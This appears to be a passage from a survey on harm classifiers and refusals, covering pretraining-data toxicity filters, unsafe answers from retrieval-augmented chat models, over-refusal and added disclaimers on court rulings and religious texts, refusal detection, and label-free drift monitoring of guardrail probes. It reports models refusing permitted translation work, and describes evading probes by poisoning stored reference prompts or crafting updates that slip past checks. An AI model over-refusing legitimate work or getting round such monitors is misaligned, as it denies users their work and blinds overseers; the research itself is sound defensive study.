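Perspective scored these pages in full because they were split into 500-character pieces, within its 501-character limit. Each page's score was the highest among its pieces. At the best threshold, 80% of the pages Perspective flagged were toxic, but it found only 51% of the toxic pages.

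Perspective's misses probably have more to do with its definition of toxicity than with document type. It found 55% of the toxic texts in OpenAI's public moderation dataset, which consists of short texts, hardly more than on whole web pages. Perspective was built mainly to detect abusive comments, but 83 of the experts' 167 toxic labels were for misinformation and other ideological harm, illegal activities or self-harm. Mendu and colleagues don't break down its misses by category, so this explanation is an inference. Jigsaw has announced that Perspective will be available only until the end of 2026, so it is not a long-term option for filtering.

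Mendu and colleagues' own classifier is a long prompt for GPT-4o. It found 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of its flags were correct. The comparison with Perspective is biased in the prompt's favour, because the researchers refined the prompt to do well on these pages, and GPT-4o had helped to select them. The prompt did worse with other language models, finding 55% of the toxic pages with Gemini 2 Flash and only 23% with Gemma 2 27B.

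GPT-4o is too expensive to run on billions of pages, so the researchers trained a small model, HarmFormer, on about 250,000 pages that GPT-4o had labeled. HarmFormer processes up to 1,024 tokens, roughly the first two or three screens of a page. The table compares F1 scores for toxic pages, with the GPT-4o prompt scored against the experts' labels and HarmFormer scored against the prompt's labels.

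| Kind of harm | GPT-4o prompt | HarmFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Ideological harm | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Hate and violence | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Any of these | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Both the prompt and HarmFormer did badly on hate and violence. Mendu and colleagues trace the prompt's low score to pages that only report a hateful statement or a violent incident, and most of HarmFormer's false alarms were on such pages too. In these categories, 41% of HarmFormer's flags were wrong and it missed 56% of the toxic pages, which the overall score of 0.85 does not show. A pornographic page is easy to recognise by its vocabulary, but a racist speech and a newspaper's account of it share most of their words, so a classifier has to work out who is speaking and whether the writer agrees.

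### What is lost when a filter misreads a genre

Mendu and colleagues also ran their prompt on a million pages each from Common Crawl (largely unfiltered), C4, and FineWeb (a newer filtered collection). The last column shows the share of deleted pages that would be merely topical if a filter removed both toxic and topical pages.

| Collection | Toxic | Topical | Topical share of deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
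| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 45% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 76% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 73% |

A filter that couldn't distinguish reporting on harm from endorsing it would delete about 14.5% of FineWeb to remove the 3.9% that is toxic. Most of the deleted pages would come from a few genres. Mendu and colleagues found more news, health and legal pages in C4 and FineWeb than in Common Crawl, which has more shopping pages. They attribute the larger shares of topical pages in C4 and FineWeb, meaning pages that discuss harm without endorsing it, to this difference.

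The percentages in the table are flag rates from a classifier that sometimes mistakes topical pages for toxic ones. If it labeled 10% of topical pages toxic and made no other errors, false alarms would account for about 0.4 of the 4.1 points in Common Crawl and about 1.2 of the 3.9 points in FineWeb. FineWeb would then have about a quarter less toxic text than Common Crawl, but false alarms on its news and health pages would make the two look almost equally toxic in the table.

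Deleting these pages can harm the resulting language model. Mendu and colleagues argue that models need topical text to learn how people discuss sensitive subjects without promoting harm. They also cite Longpre and colleagues (2024), who warn that overly aggressive filtering may make a model's output more toxic. A developer who deletes too many modern web pages can crawl more, but the supply of digitised 18th-century text is limited, and Arnett and colleagues regard removing too much of it as almost as bad as removing too little.

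Such losses are also easy to overlook. Nobody complains when a filter discards a newspaper from 1850, as a forum user might over a wrongly deleted comment, and anyone who later inspects the training data sees only the pages the filter kept.

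## Refusals when the request comes with a document

A document in the prompt can change both whether a chat model declines a request and whether a researcher's program recognises the reply as a refusal. Researchers usually count refusals with such a program, so the two effects are easy to confuse.

### Harmful questions with harmless paragraphs

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven chat models. The models received each question first alone, then with five English Wikipedia paragraphs found by keyword search and an instruction to answer only from those paragraphs. Llama Guard 2 labelled the answers safe or unsafe. The researchers counted a paragraph as harmful only if both Llama Guard 2 and Llama 3 70B flagged it. Only 5.3% of the sets of five contained at least one harmful paragraph.

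The table shows the share of answers that were unsafe for seven of the models.

| Chat model | Question alone | With harmless paragraphs | With a harmful paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
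| Zephyr 7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Harmful paragraphs made unsafe answers much more likely, but they were too rare to explain most of the increase. About 82% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers came when the paragraphs were harmless. Even one paragraph could change a model's behaviour considerably, and more paragraphs tended to produce more unsafe answers.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers to requests that included harmless paragraphs. In some, the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as turning a text on how to counter climate change denial into a speech promoting denial. In others, it added harmful information from its training, despite the instruction to use only the paragraphs. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that safety training on questions without documents does not carry over to summarising sources, and that a model that does not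 refuse then draws on anything it learned in training.

Gemma's low rate is misleading because some of its apparent caution was poor reading comprehension. When An and colleagues gave the models 445 harmless questions along with paragraphs that contained the answers, Gemma refused 22.2% of them, and no other model refused more than 4.7%. Gemma often failed to recognize that the paragraphs held relevant information. All eleven models date from 2024 or earlier. Llama Guard 2 may also make different mistakes on the two kinds of answer.

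### Documents with and without the answer

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions, each of which a particular Wikipedia article answers. The models received each question with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that did not, and with random harmless documents. The table shows how often the models answered correctly, which requires having the information and not refusing to give it.

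| Chat model | Question alone | Answer in documents | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The researchers also had three guard models label the replies, and counted a reply as unsafe if at least two flagged it. Every model gave unsafe replies most often when the documents contained the answer and least often when the documents were random, so added length alone does not explain the problem. When the documents were on the same topic but did not contain the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as with no documents, or safer. Phi-4 was slightly less safe, and Qwen was clearly less safe.

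An and colleagues' explanation therefore fits Qwen better than it fits the other models. But the newer questions ask for facts from particular articles. A small model may not know those facts, so it may have had less harmful knowledge to add.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also sorted the refusals by reason. As the documents became less relevant, more refusals cited missing information instead of harm. A model that declines only because the documents lack the answer may well comply when they contain it. Many other replies were neither unsafe nor refusals, such as general advice on protecting a network from the attack in question.

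*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) measured refusals by five models on four benchmarks of bias and harm. Models with access to retrieval refused harmful requests almost as rarely as versions that developers had altered to prevent refusals. Safety instructions in the prompt raised the refusal rate, but it usually stayed lower than without retrieval.

### The same harmful text in nine tasks

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave nine chat models 1,357 harmful texts and asked them to perform nine ordinary tasks on each. On average across the models, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 51% of translations, 40% of summaries, 35% of explanations and 32% of polished versions, but only 7% of posts that the models wrote on the text's topic. Across all nine tasks, it flagged 4% of Llama 3's replies,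 36% of GPT-5.2's and 39% of Gemini 3 Pro's.

These differences don't measure how often the models refused each task. A faithful translation repeats everything in the original, while a summary may leave out the worst sentences, so the classifier would flag more translations than summaries even if the models never refused either task. Chu and colleagues also used the classifier to select the original texts, so it had flagged all of them. Its accuracy was only about 80% on 600 human-labelled replies.

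A model can give a harmless reply without refusing the request. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), an automated audit of 200 harmless Chinese and Hindi answers from small models classified 40% as genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model had declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer.

Chu and colleagues count translating a harmful text as a failure, and cite a professional code that requires translators to refuse some material. A court translator or a historian would regard the refusal as the failure, so a model can't meet both standards on the same text.

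None of these experiments presents the same content as a question, a coding task and a browser task. *SafeArena* (2025) tested browser agents and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of direct harmful requests, while Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused. These figures don't show how the browser affected refusals, because the study didn't test the same requests in a chat window.

### Refusing harmless work on documents about harm

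Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. The best-known test, XSTest, has 250 handwritten prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to make one's wife explode with laughter. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* that current models largely pass it. *OR-Bench* (2024) generates such prompts automatically and has more than 80,000, according to Wuhrmann and colleagues. *FalseReject* (2025) has 16,000 queries, and 29 models often over-refused in its tests. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds conversations of several turns. All these tests use requests that sound dangerous in the user's own words, but in document work the request is plain and the document describes the harm.

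In *COVER*, Sullutrone, Vigliermo and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models eight tasks on passages that Llama Guard 3 had flagged in English versions of the Talmud and the Hadith, a collection of Islamic traditions. Among models with more than a few refusals, the average refusal rate was 12% for answering questions and higher for tasks such as translation and summarising. Without a system prompt, Llama 2 refused 1% of the questions, 11% of the summaries and 31% of the translations.

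The system prompt sometimes mattered more than the task. Llama 3's refusal rate for extracting keywords rose from 0% with no system prompt to 100% with one that stressed ethics. With the same prompt, GPT-4o mini refused 78% of the Hadith translations. But Phi-4 refused almost 60% of them with no system prompt and fewer with either of the two prompts tested. Refusals generally fell as the researchers added more passages, but rose with the number of flagged passages among them.

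*COVER* ran each prompt five times and counted it as refused if any reply was a refusal, so its refusal rates are higher than a user would see in a single attempt. If a model refuses 10% of the time, independently on each run, this method gives a rate of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The main comparison of tasks also used only 60 Hadith and 71 Talmud samples, all selected because a guard model had flagged them.

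Wuhrmann and colleagues used rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, whose staff translate and summarise criminal cases with language models. They chose the 100 most severe passages from 648 candidates, most of them about sexual offences, and made versions in German, French, Italian and English. From these they built 5,200 requests for translations and summaries, and ran each three times. They also counted disclaimers, which are warnings a model adds to work it has completed.

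| Chat model | Summaries refused | Translations refused | Summaries with disclaimer | Translations with disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

Gemma 4 and Qwen3 refused about equally often, but Gemma 4 added a warning to more than a quarter of its translations, which a test that counted only refusals would not record. A clerk would have to remove each warning, because a translation of a ruling should contain only what the court wrote. The two models that often refused did so more for summaries than for translations, while Llama 2 in *COVER* did the reverse, so the task most likely to be refused depends on the model.

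Refusal rates also vary with the output language. Llama 3.3 refused 13.6% of translations into French and 1.9% of those into German. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports a similar effect in a general translation test, where GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of its translations. For example, the content filter allowed a sentence about an exploding apartment in Polish but blocked it in Czech.

The researchers searched more than 15,000 rulings for severe material to find these 100 passages, so most court documents would cause fewer refusals. The passages' severity does make the zeros for Qwen3 more impressive.

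Retrieval can cause over-refusal too. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) gave Llama 3 8B harmless questions with a mix of harmless and harmful passages. Refusals rose steeply with the share of harmful passages and were rare on financial topics. The study compared subjects rather than document types. In medicine, *HealMed* (2026) found that four commercial models explicitly refused at most 0.44% of open-ended questions, but the questions came without patient records. None of these tests covers novels either.

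### How programs recognise a refusal

The simplest recogniser counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a list of 31 phrases on 200 replies from 32 models in a study of biosecurity risks. Of the replies the list flagged, 93.0% were refusals, but it found only 53 of the 94 refusals. The list would have given a refusal rate of about 28%, when the true rate was 47%. Most of the refusals it missed used indirect language.

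Phrase lists do better on simpler replies. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that phrase matching gave the same label as human annotators for 90.0% of replies to XSTest. The guard model WildGuard, which also labels refusals, gave the same label as the humans for 96.3%. These figures exclude replies on which the annotators disagreed.

When a request comes with a document, a list of refusal phrases can flag a reply that is not a refusal or miss one that is. A faithful translation of a novel may contain "I cannot" in a character's dialogue, and an agent may write "I cannot open this file" before it tries another way. Chu and colleagues note that a model may also apologise, write "however" and then provide the harmful content. Other replies begin with two pages of summary and then stop with a remark that the rest is unsuitable, which matches no phrase on the list.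 Some programs check only the opening words, so they would miss even a standard refusal phrase on the third page. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an English phrase list that missed a refusal because the model had written it in Swahili, the language it was supposed to translate into.

A language model judge can apply a rule suited to the task. For example, when the judge in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) checked edited social media posts for refusals, it did not count a reply as a refusal if the reply could itself be a post, however moralising it was.

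Judges' rules differ most on partial answers. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) counts a partial answer as compliance if it includes harmful details. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) groups partial answers with refusals. A reply that helps at first and then declines could therefore raise the refusal rate in one study and lower it in the other.

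Language-model judges usually agree well with people on whether a reply is a refusal:

- In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a judge matched the human labels on 95 of 100 pairs of a query and a reply.
- In *Door-in-the-Face Requests*, two judges matched a human reader on 91.0% of 89 replies, most of them chosen to be difficult, such as long refusals and refusals without the usual phrases. The sample left out 11 replies on which the judges disagreed with each other. In seven of the eight errors, the judges saw a refusal where the reader saw compliance.
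- In *COVER*, a judge matched two human annotators on all 100 sampled answers, which came from the tasks on religious texts.

Identifying the reason for a refusal is harder. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, a judge that separated refusals for safety from refusals for missing information agreed with people on 85% of replies. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) asked language models to sort refusals into much finer categories, and even the best model matched the human majority only about half the time.

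Agent logs raise a further problem because one run contains many messages. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) uses a judge to label each message an agent writes on the AgentHarm benchmark, and counts a run as refused if the judge finds a refusal in any message. An agent that completes three harmful steps and declines the fourth therefore gets the same label as one that declines immediately. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of messages, as it does with the number of passages in a long document. *SafeArena* instead has GPT-4o read the whole log, which avoids this problem but requires the judge to find one refusal in a long text.

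None of these agreement figures comes from agent logs, novels or court rulings, and none compares one document type with another. If a recogniser finds 90% of the refusals in short chat replies and 56% of those in long document replies, a model that refuses 40% of requests in both settings will appear to refuse 36% in chat and 22% with documents.

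## Detecting degradation without labels

An operator who moves a classifier to a new document type usually has many unlabelled documents of that type, the classifier's scores on them, and some labelled documents of the old type. Labelling the new documents takes a lot of reading, so researchers have developed ways to detect a loss of accuracy without new labels. Each method depends on an assumption that the unlabelled documents can't confirm.

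### The limit on every method

Suppose a classifier flags 50 of the 1,000 documents in an archive. Its error rate is zero if those 50 are the only harmful documents, and at least 5% if all 50 are harmless. The texts and scores are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to determine the error rate without labels.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, in general, estimating accuracy without labels is as hard as solving the classification problem itself. Even someone who knew everything about the labelled source data, and everything about the new texts except their labels, could work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new texts only if the assumptions about how the new texts differ from the source data left a single possibility for P(*y* | *x*), the probability that a given new text is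 harmful. Anyone who knew that probability for every text could already build the best possible classifier.

Ruling out a change in the definition of harm isn't enough. Suppose the classifier flags every text that contains a threatening phrase. On a forum, it flagged 240 of 1,000 comments, namely all 200 harmful ones and 40 of the 800 harmless ones. The 50 flags in the archive then have at least two explanations:

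- Under covariate shift, a text with a threatening phrase is as likely to be harmful as before, so 5 in 6 of the flags are right. About 8 of the 1,000 documents have the wrong label, an error rate of 0.8%.
- Under a pure base-rate shift, harmless texts are the same as before and only their share has changed. On the forum, 5% of harmless comments contained a threatening phrase, so 50 flags are what one would expect from an archive with no harmful documents at all. Every flag is wrong, and the error rate is 5%.

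Garg and colleagues give a similar example with normal distributions. A method that is correct under covariate shift will be wrong under base-rate shift, and the data doesn't show which shift has occurred.

An operator who could be sure of covariate shift could reweight the old test results to estimate performance on the new data. If long comments made up 10% of the old forum and make up 40% of a new one, errors on long comments count four times as much, and errors on short comments count two thirds as much. But this works only if every kind of text in the new data also occurs in the old data. Reweighting test results from a forum can't show how the classifier performs on novels, because the forum contains none.

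### Testing whether the data has changed

A two-sample test checks whether two samples could plausibly come from the same source. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many versions of the following procedure:

1. Take a sample of old texts that the classifier did not train on, and a sample of new ones.
2. Reduce each text to one or a few numbers, such as the classifier's scores.
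3. Compare the two sets of numbers. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this by finding the score at which the shares of texts below it differ most.
4. Raise an alarm if the difference is larger than chance would normally produce.

For example, if 30% of old texts and 55% of new ones score below 0.1, the difference at that score is 0.25. Two samples of 200 texts each from the same source would show a maximum difference above about 0.14 only 5% of the time, so the test would raise an alarm at 0.25.

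Rabanser and colleagues used images rather than text. They altered two image collections, for example by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing part of a class. The tests worked best on the classifier's output probabilities, where they detected 47% of the simulated shifts from 100 images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. Another approach trained a program to tell old images from new ones and checked whether it beat guessing. This detected only 21% of the shifts from 100 images, but 67% from 10,000. Shifts that affected few of the images were harder to find. When only a tenth of the images had changed, the tests on output probabilities detected 25% of shifts from 100 images.

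These tests detect changes in the data, which may or may not reduce accuracy. In one experiment, the old images showed objects from one side and the new images showed the same objects from the other. The tests correctly reported a difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new images. Definition shift causes the opposite problem. The correct labels change, but the texts and their scores stay the same, so the tests detect nothing.

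Someone who moves a classifier from tweets to novels already knows that the texts differ, so a test that detects the difference adds almost no information. A difference in the classifier's scores doesn't show that it has become less accurate either, since a lower share of harmful texts could explain the whole difference. The tests are more useful for changes that nobody announced, for example when a chatbot's users start pasting contracts into their messages. To find out whether a shift reduces accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the new examples that look least like the old ones.

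### Working backwards from the flag rate

If only the share of harmful texts has changed, an operator can calculate the new share. A confusion matrix is a table showing how often a classifier gives each output to texts with each correct label. For a yes-or-no classifier, it contains the false positive rate *f* and the miss rate *m*. Lipton, Wang and Smola used this matrix in a 2018 method called black box shift detection. In the two-label case, the calculation rearranges the formula for the flag rate *q*:

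π = (*q* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

Here π is the share of harmful texts in the new data. Suppose the classifier had a false positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10% on labelled comments from one forum, and it flags 3% of the comments on another. Then π = (0.03 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.01), or about 2.2%. The classifier catches 90% of these harmful comments, which is about 2.0% of all comments, so roughly two thirds of its flags are correct.

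Rabanser and colleagues note that the method requires an invertible confusion matrix. With two labels, this means 1 − *m* − *f* must not be zero. If it is zero, the classifier flags harmful and harmless texts equally often, so the flag rate does not depend on the share of harmful texts.

The method also assumes that *f* and *m* stay the same, which is plausible for two similar forums but not for a forum and a collection of crime novels. If the novels' vocabulary raises the false positive rate to 3%, a collection with no harmful books would also have a flag rate of 3%, and the formula would still give a harmful share of 2.2%. Occasionally the result shows that something is wrong. For example, a flag rate of 0.5% would give a negative share, which means *f* has fallen or the samples were too small.

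When harm is rare, small errors in *f* cause large relative errors in π. If the false positive rate is estimated at 1% from 10,000 harmless texts, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points. This alone makes π uncertain by about 0.11 points, which is eleven times the true share in an archive where 0.01% of documents are harmful.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence in its predictions. If the classifier is well calibrated on the new texts, an average of 0.85 means that about 85% of the predictions are right. But classifiers calibrated on one kind of data are often badly calibrated on another.

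Garg and colleagues propose a method called average thresholded confidence, which doesn't take the confidence values literally:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled texts of the old type. Suppose it is 8%.
2. Find the confidence level that 8% of those texts fall below. Suppose it is 0.72.
3. Run the classifier on the new texts. The share with a confidence below 0.72 is the estimated error rate.

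If the classifier's confidence is below 0.72 on 20% of the new texts, the estimated error rate is 20%. The method assumes that the share of low-confidence texts still matches the share of errors, but the low-confidence texts don't have to be the misclassified ones.

Most of the tests used images, but two used text. On product reviews, the estimated accuracy was off by an average of 1.6 percentage points. On a benchmark of online comments, it was off by 7.1 points. Average confidence was off by 11.0 points on the same benchmark after calibration and 16.8 before. The old and new texts in that benchmark were all comments, so it didn't test a change of document type.

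A closer analogy comes from tests that kept the same image classes but changed their members, as if a classifier trained to recognise dogs were tested only on unfamiliar breeds. A threat in a novel's dialogue could similarly be an unfamiliar member of the harmless class. With one version of the method, the average error ranged from 7 to 18 points across four of these image tests, compared with 4 to 10 points for familiar members.

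Even a correct estimate of overall accuracy doesn't separate misses from false alarms. Where harm is rare, it therefore gives no more assurance about the miss rate than Ben-David and colleagues' bound on total error does.

Confident errors are the main weakness of these estimates. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple toxicity classifier using a balanced set of 10,000 online comments. The classifier read embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each text. The researchers trained it on the original embeddings, then added noise to those of the test comments. The AUC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, the level of guessing, and accuracy fell to 51.7%. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator who relied on it would have overestimated accuracy by about 21 points. Confidence was above 0.8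 for 72% of the wrong verdicts.

The noise was meant to imitate an update to the language model, but Sahoo and colleagues warn that real updates may change embeddings differently. The noise was also larger than their description suggests, because their formula for random noise adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the embedding's 896 numbers. The total noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, while the embedding has a length of 1. The experiment shows that confidence can stay high while accuracy collapses, but not how often this happens in practice.

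### Monitoring a stream of documents

Documents often arrive continuously, and an operator who repeats a test every week will eventually get a false alarm. With independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Podkopaev and Ramdas solved this problem for streams of labelled data with confidence sequences, which are error margins that remain valid no matter how often someone checks them. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, extended the method to unlabelled data:

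1. Use labelled data to train a second model, the error estimator, to predict how wrong the classifier will be on each item.
2. On other labelled data, choose a cutoff for the predicted error. At most 20% of the items above it should be ones that the classifier handled well, and it should catch as many of the others as possible.
3. Run the estimator on every new item and record the share above the cutoff so far, *a*.
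4. Subtract *b*, the share of all the labelled items that were above the cutoff although the classifier had handled them well.
5. Raise an alarm if *a* − *b*, less a margin for sampling error, exceeds the original share of high-error items plus a similar margin and any increase that the operator is willing to tolerate.

Suppose the classifier was wrong on 5% of the labelled texts and *b* is 1%. If the estimator places 12% of the new documents above the cutoff, subtracting *b* gives an estimated error rate of at least 11% on those documents. If the margins total two points, this raises the alarm, because 11% is more than two points above 5%.

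The method guarantees that the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level chosen in advance, such as 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. This guarantee holds only if the share of wrongly suspected items in the stream doesn't rise above *b*. Amoukou and colleagues found that this condition held in only about half of the shifts they tested. In the other half, the share often exceeded *b* by less than one percentage point.

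All the tests used images or tables of data. On four tables, a more sensitive version of the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% of the alarms false. The method worked even though its estimators predicted the size of individual errors poorly, explaining only about 10 to 26% of the variation.

A harder test used US census data. For each state, the researchers trained an income classifier and an error estimator on 2014 data, then applied them to other states and later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. In an image test, by contrast, most errors were on images of blond men. The estimator had trained on part of the same dataset, so it had presumably seen examples of this group, which later became more common. An error estimator trained on tweets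 would have no examples of errors on novels.

A new document type could also break the assumption behind the guarantee. Suppose the estimator has learned that the classifier often mislabels tweets containing the word "kill". On crime novels, it would flag a large share of passages as likely errors even if the classifier had correctly cleared them all, raising a false alarm. If the classifier instead missed threats in a form that never occurred in tweets, the estimator might flag none of them and raise no alarm.

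### A fixed threshold after a model update

Changing the language model that a probe runs on can also shift the probe's scores. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect on real updates. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold so that about 1% of harmless prompts exceeded it. They then replaced the language model with its successor and reran the same prompts with the probes and thresholds unchanged.

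Their main results cover 18 cases from 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when Mistral 7B's chat version replaced its base model. The AUC fell by only 0.0058 in that case and changed by no more than that in any other. The table shows five of the cases. A ratio of 2 in the second column means the false positive rate doubled.

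| Update | False positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught, before | Harmful prompts caught, after | AUC, before | AUC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% | 42.7% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
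| OLMo 2 7B, last training step | 1.06 | 83.1% | 83.5% | 0.986 | 0.986 |

These results show the same silent degradation as the earlier example in which all scores move together, but measured on real models. The fourth row is the most worrying because the probe's detection rate fell by half, yet users would have noticed only that it wrongly flagged fewer of their messages.

With a target false positive rate of 1%, the actual rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cases in the first part of the study, where most updates turned a base model into a chat model. It at least doubled in two of the nine cases in the second part, where most updates were to chat models. But the way the prompts were presented also differed between the two parts, so the results don't show which kinds of update are most dangerous. With a target of 5%, the rate at least doubled in five of the 18 cases and fell by more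 than half in one.

A smaller experiment suggests that the kind of training matters. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the same Mistral model on different datasets and measured the probe at many layers. After 25 steps, the false positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times the target for general instructions and 21 times for a safety dataset. They suggest that safety training moves even harmless prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. They trained only once on each dataset, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

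### A check on stored harmless prompts

A random sample of new traffic would mix harmful and harmless prompts, but the prompts that originally set the threshold are known to be harmless. Shire and Kim therefore run these stored prompts through the updated model and estimate the false positive rate from the mean and spread of their scores. Let *T* be the threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ the mean and standard deviation of the scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the values afterwards. The estimated ratio of the new false positive rate to the old one is

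*G* = *Q*((*T* − μ₁) / σ₁) / *Q*((*T* − μ₀) / σ₀)

where *Q*(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than *z* standard deviations above its mean. The check flags the update if *G* is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

For example, suppose that before the update the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33, so *Q* is 1%. After the update, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.1. The threshold is now (2.33 − 0.5) / 1.1 = 1.66 standard deviations above the mean, so *Q* is about 4.8%. *G* is 4.8, so the check flags the update. Ignoring the wider spread would give an estimate of only 3.4% for *Q*.

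Shire and Kim compared this check with four others on 156 layer-level cases from probes at many layers of the models in the first part of the study. They counted a case as damaged if its false positive rate had at least doubled or had fallen by at least half. The ranking check, adapted from a benchmark by Duan, flags an update if the AUC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
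|---|---|---|
| Mean and spread of stored scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts at or above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on stored scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 47.9% | above 89.8% |
| Ranking check | 1.9% | 100% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged nearly half of the undamaged cases because it reacts to changes anywhere in the scores, including those far below the threshold. Average thresholded confidence missed half of the damage at the chosen cutoff, but it ranked the cases slightly better than the mean-and-spread check, so a different cutoff might have worked better. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the formula.

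These percentages have no error margins, and layers of the same model are not independent cases. The mean-and-spread check also missed most of the few damaged layers after the Qwen 2.5 update, and it wrongly flagged most of the few undamaged ones after the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1.

Because the check uses only harmless prompts, it can't directly detect a rise in missed harmful prompts. Shire and Kim built updates that reduced detection of one category of harm while leaving the scores of other prompts roughly unchanged. For one of the three categories they targeted, three of five attempts cut detection by at least ten points without setting off either this check or the ranking check. A small set of labelled harmful prompts, kept secret from the attacker, revealed the loss.

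### Re-setting the threshold

If the false positive rate has changed, an operator can use the new scores of the stored prompts to choose a new threshold. With 1,000 stored prompts and a target rate of 1%, at most ten prompts may score at or above the threshold. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim tried this, the average false positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target.

Re-setting the threshold doesn't restore the old detection rate. In the Mistral update with the largest increase, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update, 79.1% after it with the old threshold, and about 35% with the new one. The 79.1% rate was largely due to the old threshold being too low after the update.

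The stored prompts must also contain no harmful ones. Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 reference prompts with the harmful prompts that scored highest after the update. The threshold is set so that ten reference prompts score above it. The harmful prompts filled all ten places, so the threshold rose above every harmless prompt in the set, and the probe caught only 0.6 to 1.7% of harmful prompts. In four of the nine cases, five harmful prompts in the reference set were enough to reduce detection by at least ten percentage points.

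This was a deliberate attack with the worst possible prompts, but ordinary unlabelled documents can do similar damage. Suppose an operator resets the threshold using 1,000 documents from an archive, assuming all are harmless when 5% are harmful. The new threshold flags about ten documents, so even if every flag is correct, the classifier catches only about a fifth of the 50 harmful ones.

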